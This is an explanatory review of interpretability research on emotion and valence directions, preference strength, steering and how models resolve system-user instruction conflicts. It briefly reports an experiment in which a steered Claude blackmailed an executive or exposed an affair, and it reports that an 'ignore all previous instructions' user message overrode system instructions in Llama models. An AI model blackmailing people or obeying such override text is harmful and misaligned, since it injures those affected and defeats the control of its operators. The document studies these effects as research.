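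The researchers then ran the stories back through Claude and recorded the residual stream about two thirds of the way through the model. They averaged it over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear, and then over all the stories for that emotion. Subtracting the average for all 171 emotions leaves a list of numbers, d, that is distinctive of one of them. Some of d may still reflect style or grammar. The researchers therefore found the main directions p₁, p₂ and so on along which activations vary in neutral text, enough of them to cover half the variance, and removed these from d:

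emotion direction = d − (d·p₁)p₁ − (d·p₂)p₂ − …

An emotion's activation at a token is how strongly the residual stream there points along that emotion's direction. When a user reports taking some Tylenol and asks for advice, activation along the "afraid" direction rises as the dose goes from safe to life-threatening, while "calm" falls. Only the dose changes between these prompts, so the directions must respond to more than emotional words.

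### Sixty-four activities and their Elo ratings

The preference experiment used 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings". They fell into eight equal groups: helpful, engaging, social, self-curious, neutral, aversive, misaligned and unsafe. Claude compared them two at a time, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings.

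In the Elo chess system, the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings R:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

All players start with the same rating. After each game, the winner takes K × (1 − P) points from the loser, where P is the winner's predicted chance of winning and K sets the step size. A surprising win therefore moves more points than an expected one. This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

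The activities' ratings correlated at 0.71 with activation along "blissful" and −0.74 with activation along "hostile". Either direction alone accounts for about half the variation in the ratings. Gilg's probe had a higher correlation on Gemma (0.87), but it was fitted to utilities. The choice of activities somewhat inflates the two emotion correlations, since a direction that only separated kind acts from fraud would also correlate well with these ratings. The two emotions are also among the most predictive of the 171.

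### What a shift of 212 points means

To test steering, the researchers split the activities into two halves and added an emotion direction to the residual stream while Claude read the activities in one half. They repeated this for each of 35 emotions. Hong reports that in the original, steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. The more strongly an emotion's activation had predicted higher or lower ratings, the more steering with that emotion shifted ratings in the same direction (a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 emotions).

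On the usual 400-point scale, a gain of 212 points turns an even choice into

1 / (1 + 10^(−212/400)) = 77%

and a loss of 303 turns it into 15%. Both figures assume that the rival activity keeps its rating. In the standard system, however, one activity's gain is another's loss, so if half the activities rise by 212 on average, the other half must fall by 212. The gap between a steered activity and an unsteered one then grows by 424 points, and an even choice becomes 92%. The original's exact Elo settings are unknown, so the true effect could be either.

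Even the larger figure is small compared with the range of Claude's existing preferences, which spanned about 2,500 points. If one activity leads another by 1,500 points, the odds in its favor are about 5,600 to 1, and narrowing that gap by 424 points still leaves odds of nearly 500 to 1. The push was also large, at half the average norm of the residual stream. Gilg and colleagues needed only 6% to control Gemma's choices almost completely, though they pushed two tasks in opposite directions. A direction fitted to choices seems to change them much more efficiently, as one would expect.

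The experiment measured preference shifts at only one steering strength, so it doesn't show whether half the strength would produce half the shift. Another Anthropic experiment suggests that the effect may not be proportional. In it, Claude played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive over an affair. Moderate steering along the "anger" direction made blackmail more common, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

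### The replication on Llama 3.1 8B

Hong repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B with the same emotions and activities and a new set of 205,200 stories. In nine of 12 short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, the direction for that emotion scored highest. The link to preference also held, as 139 of the 171 directions had correlations with Llama's ratings above 0.3 in absolute value. The correlation was 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile", almost the same as the figures for Claude.

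The steering result did not replicate:

| Steering direction | Average shift in Elo | Even choice becomes, if the rival's rating is fixed | Even choice becomes, if the rival shifts equally the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, "blissful" | +212 | 77% | 92% |
| Claude, "hostile" | −303 | 15% | 3% |
| Llama, "content" | −4.6 | 49.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama, "hostile" | +0.7 | 50.1% | 50.2% |

Only 3 of the 35 directions moved Llama's ratings the expected way. Across emotions, the correlation between prediction and steering was −0.962, opposite in sign to Claude's. Hong counts this as a success on one of eleven checks, because the criterion ignored the sign, and as a failure on another. Both are better counted as failures. A strong correlation among shifts this small shows that steering had a systematic effect, but not that the directions control Llama's preferences.

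Hong attributes the reversal to the bad activities. Steering with positive emotions raised the ratings of helpful activities, as expected, but lowered the ratings of unsafe and misaligned ones by more, so the average effect was negative. An earlier, smaller run without several of the bad categories had given the expected sign for all ten emotions tested. If Hong is right, positive steering strengthened Llama's existing preferences instead of making every option more appealing, and averaging over all activities hides this. Hong's explanation doesn't account for why Claude behaved differently with the same eight categories.

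Hong attributes the tiny shifts to Llama's weaker preferences, which show up as smaller gaps between logits. This explanation doesn't work well, because a given change in logits moves a choice rate most when the options are close, so weak preferences should be easier to shift. Llama's ratings also spanned about 1,200 points, nearly half of Claude's range, but its shift for a positive emotion was only about a fiftieth of Claude's.

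The choice of layer may matter more. Hong steered at layer 21 of 32, two thirds of the way through Llama. That may have been too late, since steering on the task's words in Gemma stopped working well after layer 26 of 62. The original description mentions steering at "middle layers", so steering at only one layer may also have weakened Hong's intervention.

### Whose feelings the directions describe

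The emotion directions came from stories, so the method didn't guarantee that they would predict which activities Claude would pick. But that source also means the activations might encode how people generally feel about an activity rather than how much Claude prefers it. Most people would feel disgust at defrauding the elderly, for example, and text written by people reflects this. Claude's choices might match the activations simply because its training gave it conventional tastes.

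Some of Anthropic's findings fit this interpretation. The directions come largely from pretraining on text written mostly by people. They also track whichever character is most relevant at the moment. When Claude writes a story, they track its characters' feelings, and they may return to Claude's own role when the story ends.

The layout of the emotions is also much the same across models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main axis along which the emotion directions differ correlates with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at 0.81 in Claude, 0.83 in Gemma 4 E4B and 0.76 in Apertus 8B. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.81 between the emotion layouts of versions of Qwen and Llama that behaved in opposite ways on measures of compliance. Since these two models have such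 similar layouts, the layout alone cannot explain why they choose differently.

Steering addresses part of the worry, because it shows that Claude's choices respond to these directions, whatever they encode. But steering along the "blissful" direction may only make an activity seem more pleasant, as a better description of it would. A sharper test would use activities on which Claude's preferences differ from most people's, such as a tedious job that Claude reliably chooses. If activation matched Claude's choices on these activities rather than people's ratings, it would be tracking the model's own preference.

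### Giving value to a meaningless option

Another way to avoid the problem is to use options that nobody has feelings about. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used labels such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". For each of seven open-weight models, they built a direction for valence, which is how positive or negative a state is. They averaged the activations for passages about states such as contentment and relief, subtracted the average for passages about states such as dread, and removed what also varied in neutral text.

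In their main test, a model wrote six passages about each of two zones without steering. The researchers then ran the same text through the model again, adding the valence direction only during the passages about one zone. They then turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. Because the text was identical in every condition, any difference in its choice had to come from the stored intermediate results for the earlier text, which the model uses when producing later tokens.

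The outcome was the change in the log-odds of choosing the steered zone, relative to a run without steering. In five of the seven models, stronger positive steering raised the log-odds more, and negative steering lowered them. The effect reversed when the models were asked which zone to avoid. Random directions and directions for large versus small or fast versus slow had much smaller effects. The two exceptions were Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, although Gilg and colleagues could easily steer Gemma's task choices.

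This is better evidence of degree than the Elo shifts, because the researchers set the amount of value and could compare it with the resulting preference. But they always left the second zone unsteered. If the model subtracts one value from the other, steering the first zone at full strength and the second at half strength should have the same effect as steering only the first at half strength.

Berg and Kaiser also tested whether steering changed only the model's own preference. They rewrote the passages to describe visits by Maya, and steering her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits did (ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in three models). When the model predicted the choice of a third person, Sam, who had visited neither zone, the prediction shifted at least as much as the model's own choice. The model apparently attaches the value to the zone itself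 and can use it when predicting anyone's choice. The value is therefore a plausible input to the model's preferences, but measuring it would not distinguish what the model prefers from what it expects people to like.

Training seems to create the link between valence and choice. Berg and Kaiser compared four stages of one model, OLMo 2 32B. The valence direction hardly changed after pretraining, but its effect on choice was small until direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model to favour answers rated better over answers rated worse. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* also supports this. It trained models in a neutral maze, without emotional text, and found that the direction for punished attempts aligned with negative emotions. A model could therefore learn about pleasant and unpleasant things from human writing and later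 start using that knowledge in its own choices.

### One axis for "good" and "true"

Gilg's probe also separated true statements from false ones, and an earlier study had found a similar overlap with a different method. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5 14B to support or oppose value statements, such as that abortion should be legal, or to rate them from 0 to 9. They recorded activations at the last token before the answer and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. The analysis did not use the model's answers, but the researchers had picked 134 statements that the model supported and opposed about equally often, so its stance was a likely source of variation.

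At layer 28 of 48, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance and correlated with the model's decision at 0.892. Steering the model along this component changed its ratings of value statements and its judgments of whether news headlines were positive or negative. It also swayed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". The researchers found a similar axis in all eight models they tested.

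They then looked at statements about simple facts, such as whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet. The statements' positions on the value axis correlated at 0.995 with their positions on an axis fitted to true and false statements. For emotionally loaded words, the correlation with a separate valence axis was 0.964. Lu and colleagues therefore named their direction the valence-assent axis, where assent means accepting a claim as true.

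Those correlations overstate how alike the axes are. If true statements form one tight cluster and false ones another, any two directions that separate the clusters will give highly correlated positions, even if the directions are far from parallel. The researchers also read the activations just before the model answered, when it had probably settled on a verdict, so the axis may represent "about to say yes" instead of how good the option seemed beforehand. Gilg and colleagues and Anthropic both took readings from the options themselves, so this is less of a problem for their directions.

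Steering along the axis changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When steered towards the wrong answer on whether "ice" comes before "house" in a dictionary, the model produced the false argument that "i" comes before "h". Steering a model towards an option may therefore make the option seem correct rather than more desirable. This could explain some of Claude's Elo shifts if the "blissful" direction overlaps with one for "right answer".

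An axis that mixes "good" and "true" is hard to read as preference strength, because either one can produce a high score. Suppose the score is the sum of value and certainty. An option with value 1 and certainty 2 scores 3, and so does an option with value 3 and certainty 0. The equal scores would suggest indifference, although the model values the second option three times as much. Lu and colleagues suggest that the axis mainly reflects a model's confidence, since in smaller models it matched the models' own answers better than it matched the correct answers.

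One could separate value from truth with statements that are true but bad, such as "smoking kills millions of people", and statements that are false but good, such as "nobody dies of cancer any more". The letter statements have no emotional content, and single words are neither true nor false, so neither set separates the two.

The dose-response results tell us less about degree than they appear to. The researchers limited their pushes to the range in which average support for the value statements rose at every step, so the steady rise on that task was guaranteed, though the rise on headlines was not. They also report that a second component seems to capture how strong a judgment is, whichever side it favours. If so, part of what an auditor would want to measure lies off the main axis. But a second component like this can also appear when the points lie along a single curve, with extreme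 judgments at the ends and mild ones in the middle. In that case, it would add no information about strength beyond what the first component provides.

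## Word order and delayed rewards as tests of degree

Choosing between tasks or resolving moral dilemmas involves many considerations, so it is hard to know how strong a model's preference should be. This is easier with narrower choices, where researchers can compare the strength of a preference with something they can count or set themselves. A two-word phrase has only two possible orders, and a delayed payment has an amount and a date.

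### "Men and women" or "women and men"

English speakers usually say "men and women", but "women and men" is also correct. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models capture how firmly usage favours one order. They took 75 such pairs in eight languages, or 600 phrases in all, and counted both orders in large collections of web text. If the counts are n₁ and n₂, the estimated share of the first order is

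p = (n₁ + 0.5) / (n₁ + n₂ + 1)

The added halves keep rare phrases from scoring exactly 0 or 1. For the models, the researchers summed the log-probabilities of the tokens in each order, subtracted one total from the other, and converted the difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry rule.

All six open-weight models were better at favouring the word order that writers use more often than at matching how much more often writers use it. Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, favoured the more common order 75.5% of the time, but its probabilities differed from the orders' shares in text by 0.232 on average. For example, a model that gives a probability of 0.70 to an order that writers use 93% of the time favours the more common order but is off by 0.23.

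Yang and colleagues then trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B's activations at the end of each phrase. The target was the distance between p and 0.5, which is 0 for an evenly split phrase and close to 0.5 for one that almost always has the same order. A phrase that splits 90 to 10 has a target of 0.4 in either direction, so a probe cannot succeed by learning only which order is more common. The best probe, at layer 14 of 36, had scores with a rank correlation of 0.576 with the targets. A probe restricted to about 12 of the 2,560 activations still reached 0.522.

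The target is a degree, but it measures preference strength in a text corpus rather than in the model. A model can represent how consistently writers use an order without favouring that order equally strongly itself. The result shows that Qwen3-4B's activations carry information about how fixed a phrase is. One could test for the model's own preference strength by training a second probe on the distance between the model's probability and 0.5, then comparing the two probes on phrases where the model and the corpus disagree. There should be many such phrases, since Qwen3-4B's probabilities had an average rank correlation of only 0.479 with the corpus shares.

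Part of the probe's success may also come from recognising the language. The researchers trained each probe on all eight languages together, and many Chinese and Japanese phrases almost always keep the same order. If every phrase in those two languages were more fixed than every phrase in the other six, a probe that only separated the two groups would score 0.75. The real data are less extreme, but even the first layer, where the model has done little processing beyond identifying the words, gave a correlation of 0.367. Scoring the probe within each language would remove this shortcut.

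The steering results need careful interpretation because adding the probe's direction at layer 14 mainly changed how strongly the model preferred the order it already favoured. For "men and women", steering lowered the probability of that order in languages where the model favoured it. In Turkish, where the model favoured the reverse order, steering weakened that preference instead. A direction that encodes strength should have this effect, since it doesn't encode which order is better.

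Pushing along a direction that sets preference strength should make preferences firmer one way and weaker the other. In most languages, however, large positive pushes weakened preferences instead of making them firmer. The negative pushes in the "men and women" example also weakened them. Yang and colleagues report no comparison with a random direction, so any large disturbance might have the same effect. The experiment shows that an intervention can weaken an ordering preference, but not that Qwen3-4B uses this direction to set the preference's strength.

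Steering had little visible effect in Chinese and Japanese, where the model's probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. This may be partly due to the choice of scale. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is hard to see on a chart of probabilities, but it lowers the log-odds by 2.3, as much as a fall from 91% to 50%.

### Money sooner or later

Choices about delayed rewards have a standard theory of how strong the preference should be. An option's value is its reward r multiplied by a weight λ that depends on the delay t:

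V = λ(t) × r

Economists often describe how people discount delayed rewards with λ(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and a higher k means more impatience. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices about delayed money fit a curve of this form.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this preference inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning first. Some of the questions offered sums of money at different dates. Others contrasted a short-term option with a long-term one without mentioning time, such as whether an organisation should focus on firefighting and troubleshooting or on building its culture and capabilities.

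The researchers trained probes on 300 questions of this second kind to classify each option as short-term or long-term from the activations at its end. Accuracy was about 80% at the first layer and peaked at 99.2% at layer 26, with one mistake in 120 held-out options. It stayed above 95% on a separate set of questions that did mention time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, so the high accuracy was not an artefact of having many activations to fit.

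But the probe's labels recorded the kind of option, not which option the model preferred or how strongly. In Gilg's ice cream example, this would be like detecting "cold" rather than "good". A separate text encoder might predict the labels nearly as well, though the researchers did not test one.

Steering with the probe's direction worked best at layers 19 to 22 and much less well at layer 26, where reading worked best. Gilg and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma. In both cases, the best layer for reading may come too late to influence the choice. At layer 22, a push of 50 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. The test used only 20 questions, and the largest useful effect came close to a push of 60, where the quality of the model's writing deteriorated.

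### Accurate categories, unreliable trade-offs

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether the model could act on what it represents by offering it a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. The prompt asked for the option with the greatest benefit by a stated deadline. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, yet the model chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time.

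That looks like indifference, but the model was following the order of the options. The table shows how often it gave the same answer after the researchers swapped them, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% |
| 6 months | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 6% | 100% |
| 2 years | 0% | 98% |
| 5 years | 6% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% |

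The small model was consistent when the deadline matched one of the two delivery dates and almost entirely inconsistent when it fell between them. Of the 30 models tested, only frontier models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose the deliverable option at least 95% of the time with these deadlines. The inconsistency is therefore not a general feature of language models, but it does occur in the small model, whose probe was almost perfect.

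The two findings are compatible because sorting options into categories is only a small part of making a trade-off. A person with k = 0.0025 per day values the $20,000 in six months at about $13,700 now, $100,000 in ten years at $9,900, and $500,000 in ten years at $49,400. They should therefore refuse the $100,000 and accept the $500,000, but a perfect classifier treats the two alike because both are long-term options. To choose reliably, the model must also represent the amounts, weight them by the delays, check the deadline and compare the results. An error at any of these steps can spoil the choice, and accuracy in classifying the options provides no evidence about how well the model performs them.

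The same study found signs that the model represents the deadline, rather than the preference, in a graded way. When the researchers plotted the activations, deadlines from seconds to centuries fell in order along a curve. Over the four tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, the points then separated into two groups, one for each choice. The model may be turning a graded quantity into a choice at these tokens. However, the evidence is visual, and a two-dimensional plot could hide differences in preference strength within each group.

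Measuring impatience through choices also gave unstable results. On a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money today and more money later, Qwen3-4B appeared far more patient than people, with a discount rate (k) of 0.0025 against 0.013. At these rates, a payment loses half its value when delayed by 400 days for the model and 77 days for a typical person. But when the researchers varied the later sum to find where the model switched its choice, the median k was 0.018, which makes it less patient than people.

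When this model reasoned before answering, it had a switching point on only 10 of the 27 questions, down from 26, and in one case it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. When told to play a patient with a history of heroin use, it took $47 today over $924 later but chose to wait for $925, though its stated reasoning favoured the immediate money both times. A k can still be fitted to such answers, but it does not describe a stable willingness to wait.

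### How choices respond to the size of a push

Several of the experiments so far treat a steady response to steering as a sign of degree. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, studied the shape of that response in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. They paired answers that did and did not express a concept, such as seeking power, and measured the log-odds of the first over the second. They call this quantity "preference", though it covers any tendency towards a concept. Their formula for its response to a push of size m is

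log-odds = (αm + β) × D(m) + b

Here α measures how well the push lines up with the direction that the model reads for the concept, β is the starting position along that direction, and b is a constant. D(m) represents how well the rest of the model can still process the altered activations. It falls from 1 towards 0 as they move away from the values that training has prepared the model for:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

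where m₀ is the push at which the activations are most normal, L sets how much disturbance the model tolerates, and p sets how quickly D falls beyond that. The values of m₀, L and p can differ between positive and negative pushes.

Suppose α = 1, β = b = m₀ = 0, L = 100 and p = 0.5. A push of 1 then changes the log-odds by almost exactly 1, and pushes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 change them by 4.5, 7.1, 8.9 and 9.7, respectively. These values reproduce the nearly straight line, bend and plateau that Xu and colleagues observed. With a higher p, the log-odds would fall back after the bend.

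The straight section ends when the distance from m₀ is no longer small compared with the model's tolerance. Because the formula squares this distance, the relevant scale is the square root of L, or 10 in this example, rather than L itself, which Xu and colleagues give as the threshold. L depends on the direction and the layer, so no single number applies to every model. Larger pushes also reduced the probability of either paired answer, which the researchers use as a measure of coherent output.

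The formula accounted for more than 95% of the variation in log-odds (R² above 0.95) in most settings, but a formula with up to nine adjustable numbers can fit most smooth curves. Predicting new questions is a harder test. For steering vectors, curves fitted to the training questions usually had an R² between 0.65 and 0.99 on test questions, but in one case it was −0.14, worse than always guessing the average. For changes to the model's weights, the test R² fell as low as −12.

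### Why a smooth response does not show a stored degree

A model's behaviour can change smoothly when a researcher adjusts its internal values, even if the model doesn't store how strongly it prefers an option. Suppose a model has only an internal flag, which in normal use is always 1 when it prefers the poem and 0 when it prefers the equation, and the model adds 6 times the flag's value to the poem's logit. If a researcher sets the flag to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, the log-odds of choosing the poem will rise in a straight line, because the arithmetic after the flag works with any number.

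Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, propose a test that avoids this problem by using only values that occur on ordinary inputs. They take a feature's value from a prompt that produces some behaviour, copy it into a matched prompt that does not, and measure how much of the original difference in behaviour between the two prompts the copied value reproduces. They also copy values in the other direction to see how much of the behaviour disappears. One feature they tested in Gemma 2 2B marks unfamiliar names. Pushing it far beyond its normal range made the model decline to answer questions, but setting it to values within that range had hardly any effect.

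Researchers could adapt this test to look for preference strength. They would take tasks with a range of fitted utilities, copy each task's value along Gilg's preference vector into the same recipient task, and check whether the recipient's choice rate rises with the source task's utility. The model, rather than the experimenter, would then supply the intermediate values.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, applied similar methods to a choice where every option is equally valid, asking Qwen3-4B to pick a whole number from 1 to 30. Models have favourites in such tasks, and instruction training changes them, according to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026). Huang and Liu found that raising the activation of one unit in layer 29 changed the answer from 17 to 15. The log-odds moved gradually as they strengthened the edit, but the answer switched abruptly, between 87.5% and 100% of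 full strength.

They had chosen that prompt because the two numbers were nearly tied, with 17 ahead by only 0.39 in log-odds. With another wording, a slightly larger edit reduced 17's lead from 10.9 to 10.6, and the answer stayed the same. Both edits moved the log-odds by about 0.4, so whether an answer flips depends heavily on how close the choice was beforehand. An auditor who counted flips would conclude that the unit mattered only in the first prompt.

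The effect also depended on which number 17 was compared with. On the original prompt, the same edit raised the odds of 17 relative to 23 but lowered them relative to 15. The unit explained little of the model's ordinary behaviour. When Huang and Liu copied its value between prompts asking for any number and prompts asking for a random one, the outputs moved slightly further from those of the prompt that supplied the value. Copying the whole residual stream at the same layer closed 42% of the gap between the two prompts' outputs.

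## When system and user instructions conflict

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) introduced the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a language model should obey the more trusted source when two sources give it conflicting instructions. OpenAI's current order of trust puts system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages, and the output of tools such as search engines (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, *IH-Challenge*, 2026).

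A system message is text that a company places ahead of the conversation. In models without a separate developer message, it also contains the developer's instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the hierarchy as a target that OpenAI's models do not yet fully meet. Guo and colleagues used further training to raise GPT-5 Mini's compliance on one set of system-user conflicts from 84% to 95%.

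Each conflict is a choice between two instructions, and a program can often check which one the model followed. That makes these conflicts easier to score than conflicts between values.

### Forty-one conflicts in eight models

For *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of instructions that no single reply can satisfy. One pair sets JSON (a data format) against plain English, another sets the past tense against the present, and another sets beginning with "Hello" against beginning with "Greetings". Code checks every reply. In the main condition, one instruction goes in the system message and the other in the user's message. Each pair appears in both arrangements, so a model that always writes plain English complies with the system message in half of the JSON trials. With 50 tasks and five wordings for each message, there are 102,500 conflict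 prompts per model.

When given only one of the instructions, the models followed it at least 94% of the time, so they could do what the instructions asked. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed the system message in 10% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 96% of trials.

A model might follow the system message just because that message comes first. The researchers therefore also put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often the first one won. Subtracting that rate gives the effect of using the system message:

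| Model | Effect of the system message on compliance |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 points |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −26 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −29 points |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues conclude that three models prioritize system instructions over user instructions, three do the reverse, and two prioritize neither. An obvious explanation for Gemma 3, one of the last two, is that its chat format copies the system text into the user's message.

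The negative scores are harder to interpret because the control both moves an instruction out of the system role and puts the two instructions in a single message. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these effects in 14 newer open-weight models. The models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when the lines shared a message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they came in separate messages. Splitting the instructions into separate messages can therefore, by itself, make models follow the first one less often.

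When Laddha and colleagues kept the messages separate and changed only the role, models were still less likely to follow an instruction in the system role if the task involved calling tools or writing files. The system role had no such effect in any configuration on formatting tasks, which most resemble the 41 conflicts. The study did not test Llama or Qwen2.5, but its results suggest that those models' negative scores may have more to do with message boundaries than with how the models treat system messages.

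Wording affected the models very differently. A system message that claimed absolute priority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points and hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's. A user message that began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions cut both Llamas' compliance to 2% or less. A researcher could measure how firmly a model sides with one source by finding how strongly the other source's message must be worded to reverse the choice.

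### Predicting the winner before the reply

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes to predict which instruction Llama 3.1 8B's reply would follow. The probes used the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, which is the average of its accuracy on trials where the reply followed the system instruction and its accuracy on trials where the reply followed the user instruction.

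Some instructions nearly always lose, whoever gives them, and some wordings nearly always win. A probe could therefore beat the 0.50 expected from guessing by recognising the conflict, without detecting anything about how the model resolves it. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a classifier on labels alone: which of the 41 conflicts it was, which wordings the messages used, and which way round the instructions were. It scored 0.80. The probe should be compared with that score rather than 0.50, so the activations add at most 17 points to what the labels predict.

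The true addition is probably smaller, because this classifier gives each label its own weight and sums them. Suppose a model always writes plain English, whether the JSON instruction comes from the system or the user. It then follows the system instruction in every trial where that instruction is to write plain English, and in no trial where it is to write JSON. The winner depends on the combination of conflict and direction, which a sum of separate weights cannot capture. A fairer baseline would have a separate label for each of the 82 combinations.

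The probe may also be detecting the next word. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to produce the first token of its reply, and in some conflicts that token ("Hello" or "Greetings", for example) shows which instruction the model is following. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe placed just before a model mentions an answer may be detecting the upcoming mention, and recommends testing whether the probe still predicts the answer after controlling for that mention.

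This matters even more for the replications. Probes reached 0.95 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.93 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.75 and 0.77 from labels. But Qwen's best result came from the last token of the finished reply, after the outcome had already been written, and gpt-oss's came from the first token of the reply.

Probes also transferred poorly between categories of instruction. On Qwen, probes trained on one category (such as formatting) and tested on another averaged 0.50, which is chance. On gpt-oss, they averaged 0.56. If these models used a single quantity to represent whether the system instruction is prevailing over the user's, a probe trained on one category should also work on the others.

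### Three directions for one outcome

The researchers fitted the probes in three ways. The first two give the kinds of direction that Sadeghi and Becker compared, a plain mean difference and one that discounts variation within each group:

mean difference = μ₊ − μ₋

mass-mean direction = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations when the system and the user win, and Σ, the covariance, records how the activations vary together within each group. The third comes from logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best predict the winner.

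The mass-mean direction scored 0.97, logistic regression 0.92 and the mean difference 0.81, each at its best layer, so the mean difference did hardly better than the labels. The three directions also had little in common. Their average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, was 0.02 between the mean difference and the mass-mean direction, 0.07 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between logistic regression and the mass-mean direction. Two random directions among Llama's 4,096 activations would typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value, so 0.02 is close to chance.

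Unrelated directions can separate the same outcomes because many activations carry overlapping information. Suppose activations x₁ and x₂ are both +1 when the model is about to follow the system instruction and −1 when it is about to follow the user instruction, but the later layers use only x₁. A probe that reads x₁ and a probe that reads x₂ will both be right every time, even though their directions are at right angles. Only changes to x₁ will affect which instruction the model follows. Because the two values always agree on ordinary prompts, a probe's accuracy on those prompts can't show which one the model uses.

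### Steering Llama towards the system message

To find a direction that does control the outcome, Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama on four of the conflicts: JSON or plain English, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and the two greetings. They collected 768 replies for each setting and excluded broken ones, because a checker can count incoherent text as following an instruction. In one setting, 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops, yet 27.6% counted as following the system message.

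| Direction added at layer 12 | Compliance with the system message |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Mass-mean direction | 15.6% |
| One conflict's own probe, push of 5 | 11% to 26% |
| Mean of the four conflicts' probes, push of 5 | 39.5% |
| Mean of the four conflicts' probes, push of 7 | 53.0% |

The mass-mean direction best separated the outcomes of these four conflicts, but steering with it barely changed them. Steering with the mean of four logistic-regression probes, one for each conflict, quadrupled compliance. Averaging may help because it keeps what the probes share and weakens what is specific to one conflict, such as JSON or verb tense. A single probe fitted to all four conflicts pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean but steered less well.

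The 53% figure combines very different results. Compliance with the system message rose above 65% in six of the eight combinations, but stayed near zero in the two where the system asked for JSON or the past tense. When those instructions were swapped with the user's, compliance reached 85% for plain English and 95% for the present tense. Llama would normally answer most questions in plain English and the present tense, so in these cases the push may only have weakened the user's unusual request. In the list and greeting conflicts, compliance rose whichever of the two instructions the system gave, which is better evidence that the direction makes Llama favour the system message.

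The 95% may be inflated too. Steering sometimes made Llama write in the future tense, and the checker counted this as present tense because it looked mainly for past-tense verbs.

Other studies have also found that a direction can separate outcomes without controlling them. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a correlation of −0.002 between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a direction can separate two groups and still have no effect if it does not line up with what the model converts into output tokens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse, directions that steer a model even though a standard readout cannot decode them.

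Good separation is still a useful sign that steering will work. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measured the ratio of the distance between two groups' average activations to the spread within each group. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the mean difference steered. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar link in 36 datasets. But both studies compared different concepts, using the same kind of direction for each, so their results help predict which concepts a researcher can steer, not which of several directions for one concept the model uses. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not try steering with the plain mean difference, although Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest it might have worked better than the mass-mean direction.

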